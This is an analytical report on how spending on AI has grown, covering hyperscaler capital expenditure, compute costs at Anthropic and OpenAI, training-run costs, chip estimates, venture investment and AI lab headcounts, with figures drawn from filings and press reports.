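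Cash spending grew faster. The Turkish press report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts the four companies' purchases in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, up 93% from $257.4 billion a year earlier. This could be a second acceleration, but part of the increase may reflect when companies paid their bills, and the more inclusive measure grew more slowly in the third quarter, at 84%.

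### Spending more than operations bring in

Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash capital spending grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23% a year. Extending both trends, it projected that spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moved that date by a quarter either way, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter. Epoch AI excluded finance leases from this comparison because a new lease requires little cash at signing.

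The third-quarter results matched the projection. Free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion at Meta and plus $18.6 billion at Microsoft, a combined shortfall of about $26 billion. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* reports that Oracle's operating cash flow was $23 billion in the quarter closest to these results, a record partly due to customers paying in advance. Even if Oracle had bought no equipment, the five companies together would still have spent more than their operations brought in.

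Trends had implied that capital spending would exceed operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but it did so earlier at both companies. Alphabet's shortfall was partly temporary, since it also paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for sales of its own chips. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies still had combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

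All five hyperscalers were profitable when Epoch AI made the projection, because companies deduct the cost of equipment over its useful life, not when they pay for it. In 2025, Alphabet's capex rose by $39 billion, but its depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment it already owns, rose by only about $6 billion. The rest of the cost will reduce profits in later years.

The companies can keep spending more than they earn if investors will lend them the money. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports that Bank of America expects hyperscaler capital spending to reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and free cash flow to be minus $163 billion. Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months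 of 2025.

If lenders became less willing and the companies had to fund all capex from operating cash flow, capex could grow only as fast as that cash flow, about 23% a year. If AI's share of capex stayed constant and price-performance improved within the same range, the computing power they buy would grow 1.6x to 2.1x a year, while total chip sales have been growing 2.5x a year.

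## What AI developers themselves spend on compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from the hyperscalers and from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, so a data center that Amazon builds in one year appears in Anthropic's costs as rent over the following years. These rents are a better measure of spending on AI development than a hyperscaler's capex, because they exclude spending on retail warehouses and ordinary cloud customers. But they include the cost of running models for users, and hardly any figures go back before 2023.

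### Anthropic's accounts

The best source is the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, because US rules require it to include audited annual accounts. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September 2026, and Anthropic published the document in October. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic's costs of this kind include cloud providers' fees, data center facilities and rent, equipment leases and energy bills.

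An amended filing put Anthropic's compute spending at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 382% from a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) compares that quarter with the $433 million Anthropic spent in 2023, and puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x a year.

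The 4x is an average over three years in which growth changed a good deal. The table breaks down those years, in billions of dollars. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the half-year totals and the growth rate for the second quarter of 2026. The other figures are calculated from Anthropic's revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute that quarter.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | A year earlier | Growth factor |
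|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2.4 | 0.43 | 5.6x |
| 2025 | 7.33 | about 2.4 | 3.0x |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 3.4 | about 0.9 | 3.6x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 5.6 | about 1.4 | 4.0x |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.9 | about 2.0 | 4.8x |

Spending growth slowed in 2025 and sped up again during 2026, but higher prices account for some of the later rise. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter compute on short-term contracts, which it called significantly more expensive than multi-year ones. If that capacity cost twice the multi-year price, all of the quarter's compute would have cost about $7.4 billion at multi-year prices, and growth would have been 3.6x, no faster than in the first quarter.

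The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, so growth in spending understates how fast developers' computing power grew in those years. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, so spending overstates the growth in computing power that year.

### OpenAI's spending before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI hasn't published accounts like Anthropic's. Press reports put its cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a 2.4x increase. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, which would be 3.1x the 2025 figure. Leaked audited accounts for 2025 roughly match the press reports. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Similar press reports have been fairly accurate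 for Anthropic. The Information's 2025 figure for Anthropic was $6.8 billion, 7% below the one in the prospectus.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that had to publish its tax returns, and its 2017 return listed $7.9 million of spending on cloud computing. The returns stopped being a useful guide in 2019, when OpenAI moved most of its work into a for-profit company. The next figure is OpenAI's forecast that it would spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, which Fortune (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT*.

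OpenAI's spending grew about 2.2x a year from 2017 to 2022 and 3.4x a year from 2022 to 2025, which looks like a real speed-up, from 1.1 doublings a year to 1.8. This comparison depends on three data points, however, and the middle one is a forecast that includes spending on data as well as computing. It also compares a research organization with a company that was serving around a billion users by 2025.

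DeepMind's UK accounts are a poor guide to its spending on compute. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and supplies its computers, so any computing charge in those accounts is a price that one part of the company sets for another.

### What the largest training runs cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of the final training run for several dozen models that were among the ten largest when they came out. They found that this cost had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with an interval of roughly 2x to 3x. Their estimates cover years both before and after ChatGPT's release.

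They counted the amortized cost of the hardware, which is the value it loses while the run is using it, plus energy. They put the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking behind GPT-4 at about $800 million, but OpenAI could go on using that equipment for years afterward. They assumed that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, by a factor of about 1.4 a year:

value at the start of the run = purchase price ÷ 1.4^(years since the chip's release)

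cost of the run = value at the start × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4^(length of the run in years)) + energy

Nvidia's A100 had been on sale for about two years when OpenAI began training GPT-4, so the $800 million of equipment had fallen in value to about $410 million. A 95-day training run used up a little over 8% of that value, or $34 million. Energy adds slightly to this, bringing the total close to the study's own estimate of $40 million.

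The series ends about a year after ChatGPT's release, and nearly all the models in it predate any spending that ChatGPT inspired, so a single line fitted to it gives a baseline for the earlier period but can't show a later speed-up. Grok 4, from July 2025, allows a rough extension. Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours, which would cost $490 million to rent at about $2 an hour. In the 2024 study, rental prices gave costs about twice as high as the amortized method did, so the comparable figure is perhaps $250 million, against about $310 million if costs had grown 2.4x a year from GPT-4.

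The cost of the largest training run seems to have stayed near its old trend, or a little below it. If the estimate of Grok 4's cost is off by a factor of two, growth since GPT-4 could be anywhere from 1.6x to 3.0x a year. The companies' total spending rose faster, at 3x to 4x a year, because they also paid for experiments and serving customers.

### From OpenAI's power capacity to chips

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so capacity roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert those figures into numbers of chips.

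OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier. To estimate the number of chips of each type, it divides that type's share of the added power by the power one chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and of other computing equipment in the building. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A Blackwell GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the H100's peak speed.

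Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is growth of about 4x a year, compared with 3x for its power supply. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more computing per watt. A gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or 480,000 GB200s, which are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s.

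Growth in either year is much less certain than the total. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, so 0.2 could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Rounding alone means power could have grown anywhere from 2.2x to 4.3x in 2024. Epoch AI also estimates a 10% chance that the figures include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for chips.

As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported cloud spending into chips using rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost the same as the power-based estimate, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about 30% higher. By the spending method, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2x in 2025, compared with 4.5x by the power method. Epoch AI trusts the power method more because OpenAI disclosed the capacity directly, whereas the spending method requires guessing how quickly the bill rose within each year.

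The evidence for other developers is weaker. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates in thousands of H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | 3.8x |
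| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | |
| SpaceXAI | | 615 | 551 to 700 | |

Anthropic's 5.7x growth estimate mixes two methods. Epoch AI worked out the 2024 figure from Anthropic's spending and the 2025 figure mainly from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's spending tripled in 2025 while rental prices fell by perhaps a quarter, which suggests growth nearer 4x. For DeepMind, Epoch AI had to assume what share of Google's chips the lab used, and it calls its 2024 assumption "a fairly unprincipled guess".

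These estimates show that leading developers' compute grew about 4x a year after ChatGPT. None of them starts before the end of 2023, so they can't show whether that was faster than before.

### Research, customers and final training runs

Research compute, which includes experiments as well as training, is the part that affects benchmark scores. Compute used to answer customers' questions doesn't directly improve the next model. Research compute's share of the total has risen at one of the two companies and fallen at the other.

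Research accounted for about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, or roughly three-quarters. Epoch AI estimates that this share fell to about half in 2025. OpenAI's spending on research compute therefore grew less than twofold that year, to between $8 billion and $9 billion, while its total compute spending grew 2.4x.

At Anthropic, spending on research compute grew faster than total compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates the split below, in billions of dollars, from the prospectus.

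| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3x |
| Free users, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4x |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9x |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8x |

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute. The research figure is a minimum because the calculation treats the whole cost of serving paying customers as compute. But the figure also includes compute for Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, which was writing most of the company's code by 2026. Some of the 4.9x therefore comes from internal use, which may speed up research but isn't training or experiments in the usual sense.

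Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose how they divided compute spending between research and serving customers when they went public in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, research accounted for 79% of compute spending at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai in the first half of that year. Both had very little revenue then, so they had few customers to serve.

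Epoch AI has found that only a minority of research compute goes into the final training runs of released models. The rest goes to experiments, failed or smaller runs, and models that are never released. GPT-4.5's training run would have taken about 150 million H100-hours, assuming 40% utilization and the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates of its compute, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 an hour, that is $300 million, about 6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Research compute can therefore grow faster than the largest training runs, even when those runs grow steadily.

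The split also changes the comparison with OpenAI's early years. In 2022 OpenAI had few users, so most of its $416 million probably went to research. If all of it did, spending on research compute grew 2.7x a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 2.2x from 2017 to 2022. Excluding the cost of serving users removes more than half of the apparent speed-up in OpenAI's spending. The rest is small enough that the weakness of the 2022 figure could explain it.

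Timing is another difficulty. Anthropic links its recent rise in revenue per compute dollar to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If developers planned that far ahead in 2022, the compute they ordered in response to ChatGPT would have arrived between December 2023 and May 2024. Epoch AI dates the faster rise in benchmark scores to April 2024, so that compute would have come too late for most of the models that began the rise. Developers can rent some capacity at shorter notice, as Anthropic did in 2026, but it costs more and a cloud company must have chips to spare.

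### Growing faster than the chip supply

OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, but the world's installed stock only tripled in 2025. The two fit together only if OpenAI's share of the stock rose:

growth in a developer's compute = growth in the world's stock × growth in the developer's share

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, assuming chips take one quarter to install. The five developers in the table above had about 6.1 million, or 38%. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services.

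For a few years, a developer's compute can grow faster than the chip industry if its share of the world's compute rises. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow theirs 4x a year. The middle column below follows that example, with the world's stock tripling every year. The right-hand column assumes the stock grows only 2.5x a year, as it eventually would if chip sales kept up the recent pace that You reports.

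| Years from start | Joint share if the world's stock grows 3x a year | Joint share if it grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | |

If the stock triples each year, the two companies would be using all of it in a little over five and a half years. If it grows 2.5x a year, that would take less than three and a half years. They would have to slow down well before then, since Google and Meta also want chips for their own models. After that, the largest developers' compute can't grow faster than the supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up 4x growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

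Some of the growth in 2026 has come from moving existing chips between developers. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a newer site. The deal increased Anthropic's compute and reduced xAI's by the same amount, without adding to the world's stock of chips.

AI developers expect a shortage of chips. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that money is a less immediate problem, at least for Anthropic, based on the scale of its buildout.

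Even the contracts Anthropic has signed imply slower growth than 4x a year. By the third quarter of 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion of compute purchases and leases, of which it expected to incur about $448 billion before December 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, less than three times its current annual rate. One more year of 4x growth would take Anthropic to nearly $160 billion a year, so it would have to commit to much more compute to keep up its recent pace. OpenAI's plans also point to slower growth. It forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from about 3x in 2024 and 2025.

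## Private and venture investment in AI companies

AI developers have generally spent more than they earned and covered the gap by selling shares to investors. Databases of these deals go back to before 2015, much further than the developers' accounts, so they allow a comparison of growth before and after ChatGPT. Investment in AI companies as a whole peaked in 2021 and was still falling in 2023. That year, investment in companies that build generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content) rose almost ninefold.

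### Ten years of deals

The longest consistent series is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI that uses deal records from the data company Quid. Private investment here means venture capital and similar purchases of stakes in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Corporate investment is a broader total that adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The table gives corporate investment from 2015 and private investment from 2017. The company counts up to 2024 come from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that reprints the figures from the 2025 edition of Stanford's report.

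| Year | Private investment ($ billion) | Growth factor | All corporate investment ($ billion) | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | | 25.4 | 572 |
| 2016 | | | 33.8 | 712 |
| 2017 | 25.7 | | 53.7 | 983 |
| 2018 | 43.1 | 1.7x | 79.6 | 1,234 |
| 2019 | 58.2 | 1.3x | 103.3 | 1,198 |
| 2020 | 73.8 | 1.3x | 221.9 | 1,406 |
| 2021 | 145.4 | 2.0x | 360.7 | 1,876 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 0.8x | 253.3 | 1,601 |
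| 2023 | 104.3 | 0.9x | 201.0 | 1,891 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 1.5x | 253.0 | 2,049 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 2.3x | 581.7 | 3,499 |

Private investment grew 1.5x a year from 2017 to 2021, fell 15% a year until 2023, and then grew 1.8x a year until 2025. The broader total grew 1.6x a year from 2015 to 2021, fell 25% a year until 2023, and then grew 1.7x a year. The number of newly funded companies, which a few huge deals can't distort, grew 1.2x a year until 2021, stayed flat until 2023, and then grew 1.4x a year.

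Venture funding of every kind fell after the 2021 boom, so the drop wasn't specific to AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI drives 38% surge in global venture capital funding* (2025) reports, using figures from the Crunchbase database, that global venture funding did not return to its 2022 levels of more than $90 billion a quarter until late 2024.

ChatGPT came out during the slump, so its apparent effect on private investment depends on which year is used to divide the series into before and after.

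| Year of the split | Growth a year from 2017 to the split | Growth a year from the split to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.54x | 1.24x |
| 2022 | 1.34x | 1.45x |
| 2023 | 1.26x | 1.82x |

Investment in AI companies grew more slowly after its 2021 peak than before it, but much faster after its 2023 low. Growth after 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT could have influenced investors, was only slightly faster than before. If investment had kept growing at its 2017 to 2021 rate, it would have reached about $820 billion in 2025, more than twice the actual figure.

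### How later editions changed the 2021 peak

Quid keeps adding companies to its database, so later editions of the AI Index raise the figures for earlier years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) put private investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion, and the current figure is 55% higher. The 2025 figure is a first estimate and may also rise. Based on the first estimates for both years, growth from 2021 to 2025 was 1.39x a year, compared with 1.24x using the current figure for 2021. Both rates are slower than growth before 2021.

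The company counts changed even more. In Stanford HAI's 2022 edition, the number of newly funded AI companies fell from 1,051 in 2019 to 746 in 2021. In the newer data, it rose from 1,198 to 1,876 over the same period. The trend in the number of AI startups can therefore reverse just because Quid found more of them.

Other databases count investment differently. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) presents a series for 2015 to 2024 based on Crunchbase, which leaves out debt and grants and fills in undisclosed deal sizes with the median of similar deals. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025) reports $120.7 billion of venture investment in the third quarter of 2025, while Crunchbase reports $97 billion. About a fifth of that gap comes from xAI, for which KPMG lists a $10 billion round and Crunchbase a $5.3 billion one.

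Stanford's series also covers only private investment. It excludes the estimated $184 billion that China's state-backed investment funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI.

### Generative AI in 2023

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* estimated that private investment in AI companies fell 7% in 2023, to $96.0 billion. Investment in generative AI rose from about $2.9 billion to $25.2 billion that year, so investment in other AI companies fell by about 30%. Total private AI investment rose 22% in the United States and fell 44% in China.

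The 2024 edition has no separate series for companies that build large models. The closest category is AI infrastructure, research and governance, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI. It received $18.3 billion in 2023, more than any other category, and nearly all of it went to American companies.

Generative AI investment grew about 1.5x a year from 2019 to 2022 and 3.9x a year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached $170.9 billion. The later rate is similar to the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute. The early data are poor, however. The series implies a total of roughly $0.8 billion for 2019, but Microsoft alone announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI that year.

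Relabeling may also have exaggerated the growth. Quid identifies generative AI companies by keywords and industry tags, which misclassifies some, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026). A company that began describing its product as generative AI after ChatGPT's success could have entered the series without changing its business. The number of newly funded generative AI companies rose from 56 in 2022 to 311 in 2025, or 1.8x a year, so most of the growth in dollars came from larger deals.

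The growth was also uneven. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) put generative AI investment at $33.9 billion in 2024, only about 19% more than in 2023. The 2026 edition reports that investment rose more than 200% in 2025. If it slightly more than tripled, that edition's revised estimate for 2024 is close to $57 billion.

S&P Global uses a narrower definition and finds less growth. It estimates that generative AI companies raised $73.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2025 and were on course to more than double their 2024 total (Struta, 2025). To match Stanford's figure for the year, they would have had to raise $97 billion in the last quarter, about five times what they raised in the third, so Stanford is probably counting more companies.

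AI companies outside generative AI received about $174 billion in investment in 2025, only a fifth more than all AI companies received in 2021. Nearly all the growth in private AI investment since the 2021 peak has therefore gone to generative AI.

### Very large rounds

The next table shows the number of private AI deals Quid recorded, by size. The first two years come from the 2024 edition of the AI Index and the last two from the 2026 edition, so part of the rise between 2023 and 2024 may reflect better coverage.

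| Deal size | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 7 | 9 | 15 | 28 | 1.9x |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 6 | 7 | 20 | 30 | 1.5x |
| $100 million to $500 million | 187 | 120 | 146 | 286 | 2.0x |
| $50 million to $100 million | 260 | 182 | 197 | 373 | 1.9x |
| Under $50 million | 2,840 | 2,641 | 2,951 | 4,464 | 1.5x |

In 2023, deals above $500 million became slightly more common and smaller ones became rarer. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* (2024) lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI among the year's biggest. If Quid counted the full amount, the deal made up 40% of generative AI investment that year, and without it private investment in all AI companies would have fallen 17% instead of 7%.

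The increase in 2025 was broader. The number of deals under $1 billion rose 1.5x to 2.0x in every size band. If the average deal size in each band stayed about the same, the money in these deals also rose 1.5x to 2.0x, compared with 2.3x for all private investment. The billion-dollar deals therefore made growth faster, but private investment would have sped up without them. The two rounds that Stanford HAI singles out, for OpenAI ($40 billion) and Anthropic ($13 billion), made up 15% of all private AI investment in 2025 and 31% of private investment in generative AI.

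AI venture funding became much more concentrated in a few companies in early 2026, according to Crunchbase's quarterly figures. In the third quarter of 2025, AI companies raised about $45 billion, or 46% of all venture funding. Anthropic, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI raised $20.3 billion of the $45 billion (Chauhan, 2025, *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows*, Reuters). In the first quarter of 2026, AI companies raised $242 billion, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarized later Crunchbase data. Four companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, raised $188 billion of that, or 78%.

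AI companies raised about 3.7 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025, when they raised roughly $66 billion. OpenAI announced its $40 billion round on the last day of the 2025 quarter. If Crunchbase counted that round in the quarter, the other AI companies raised about $26 billion. Companies outside the top four raised $54 billion a year later, so on that assumption AI funding without the largest rounds about doubled. Multiplying the first-quarter 2026 total by four would give almost $1 trillion for the year, but that assumes four exceptional rounds every quarter, so there is no reliable growth factor for 2026 yet.

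### Commitments and money that returns to the investor

Databases usually record the full size of a round when the companies announce it, even if the investor pays in installments. Microsoft called its 2023 investment in OpenAI "multiyear". If it paid the $10 billion evenly over four years, generative AI companies received $17.7 billion in 2023 instead of the recorded $25.2 billion, and their funding grew about sixfold that year, not ninefold. The money arrived more gradually than the series suggests, so some of it could not have bought computing power in 2023.

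Some investors in AI developers also supply their computing. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and rents computers to it, and Amazon and Google have a similar relationship with Anthropic. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on renting the company's servers, the investment total rises by $10 billion, and the developer's compute bill rises by the same amount over the next few years. The cloud company's capital spending also rises, because it has to buy the servers. Treating the three increases as separate evidence of growth would count the same computers three times.

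The investment in such a deal is real, since the developer gets computing power, but the supplier gets its cash back as revenue and can invest it again. Investment totals can therefore grow faster than the money entering the industry from outside.

### The debt behind Anthropic's computers

Deal totals can also be too low, because developers increasingly use computers that other companies have bought with borrowed money. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue, it announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, almost four times the $13 billion Anthropic had raised by selling shares two months earlier.

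Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, finances more than a gigawatt of systems built on Google's TPU chips. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo lend to a company set up for the deal, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest part of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which is repaid last. Repaying the $34.5 billion over five years would cost about $7 billion a year before interest, roughly what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

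Companies developing five data centers took out separate loans for the buildings, totaling about $15.2 billion. The data centers will provide 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay its rent.

None of this borrowing counts as private investment in Stanford's series, because the lenders get no shares in Anthropic. Even a database that included debt might omit it, since the borrowers are equipment and property companies. Estimates of chip sales do include the chips, and Anthropic's payments will appear in its accounts over the life of the leases.

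Lenders agreed to much of this financing in early 2026, so leaving it out makes the recent growth in AI funding look slower than it was. The effect could become much larger, because Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take up to $700 billion, about twice all private AI investment in 2025. Lenders have so far committed only the first $34.5 billion.

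## Counts of AI research staff

AI developers spent much of the money they raised on computers, but they also hired many people. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and roughly 4,500 three years later, and Anthropic grew even faster. These counts include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, so they are at best a rough guide to the number of researchers. Few reliable figures exist from before ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell whether growth sped up.

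### What each source counts

Staff numbers come from five kinds of source, which differ in whom they include.

| Source | Who it includes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements, including share prospectuses | Everyone the company employs on a given date | Companies choose when to disclose a figure |
| Press reports | Usually the same people, according to insiders | Rounded and irregular |
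| DeepMind's UK accounts | The average number of people the UK company employed during the year | Leave out Google's other AI researchers |
| Market-research firms such as PitchBook, RocketReach and LeadIQ | People who seem to work at the company, judging partly from LinkedIn profiles | The firms often don't publish their methods |
| Authors of published papers | People who named the company on at least one paper that year | Misses researchers who don't publish |

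A prospectus is the most reliable of these, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) presents a database with staff counts for the main developers, which Epoch AI takes from company disclosures and media reports, not from market-research firms.

DeepMind's UK accounts are hard to use for comparing headcount before and after ChatGPT. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. The accounts don't cover all of the merged lab, and a count that did would jump in 2023 even if Google had hired nobody.

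### Checking the figures for 2023

The Information reported in late 2023 that OpenAI's staff had grown from 375 in February to 770, and Anthropic's from 85 at the start of the year to 300. It also reported that Cohere, which develops language models, had grown from 150 to 275, and Synthesia, which makes video-creation software, from 139 to 300. Together, the four companies employed 2.2 times as many people as they had early in the year. The Information chose them to illustrate a hiring boom, so AI startups in general probably grew more slowly.

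Other evidence supports the figures for late 2023. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, news organizations reported that more than 700 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a year later that his company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, according to *Anthropic*, an investment firm's profile of the company by Guo, Ao and colleagues.

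Anthropic's 2022 headcount is less certain. Guo and colleagues put its staff at 1,097 in 2025, up 471% since 2022, which implies about 190 employees in 2022. If that is right, Anthropic grew about 1.6x in 2023, not 3.5x. But their 2025 figure is well below what Anthropic's own filings imply for most of that year, so The Information's figure of 85 employees in 2022 is probably more accurate.

### The dispute over OpenAI's size

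Market-research firms and the press roughly agreed on OpenAI's headcount until the end of 2023. After that, the market-research figures were about twice the press figures. The two kinds of data also give different growth rates. The first two columns of figures below come from trends fitted in autumn 2025, mostly to market-research estimates, and the last comes from Epoch AI's data.

| Developer | Staff in autumn 2025, mostly from market research | Growth a year | Growth a year from Epoch AI's data |
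|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0x | 1.7x |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4x | 3x |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4x | |

Uncertain dates account for some of the difference. Some market-research figures give only a year, so an analyst has to pick a day, and that choice can change a growth factor by as much as 0.4. This could explain all of the gap for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

Later reports suggest that the press was right about OpenAI's size. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report from March 2026 that the company planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year. According to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, it had roughly 4,500 at the time and would have to hire about 12 people a day. If OpenAI had employed 7,400 people in autumn 2025, it would have lost about 40% of them by early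 2026, during a hiring boom. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has also cautioned against the higher numbers.

Nobody outside the market-research firms knows why their estimates are so high. They may include contractors, or former employees who haven't updated their LinkedIn profiles.

Google DeepMind's headcount of 6,700 is harder to check, and half the data behind its trend come from one source. But Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* describes OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 as still well behind Google DeepMind, which suggests that 6,700 is less than double the true number. If it were double, DeepMind would have had about 3,350 staff, fewer than the roughly 3,700 OpenAI had that autumn even if the market-research figure for OpenAI was also double the real one.

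### Anthropic's headcount from its prospectus

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog post on the prospectus. That was more than five times the number at the end of 2024, according to an amended filing cited by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic therefore had fewer than about 1,060 employees at the end of 2024, which is consistent with Amodei's figure of 950 that November.

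The filings also allow an estimate for September 2025. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that revenue per employee over the previous twelve months was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Working back from Anthropic's reported growth rates, its revenue was about $2.53 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $0.20 billion in the last quarter of 2024. Dividing the total by revenue per employee gives

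$2.73 billion ÷ $1.4 million ≈ 1,950 employees.

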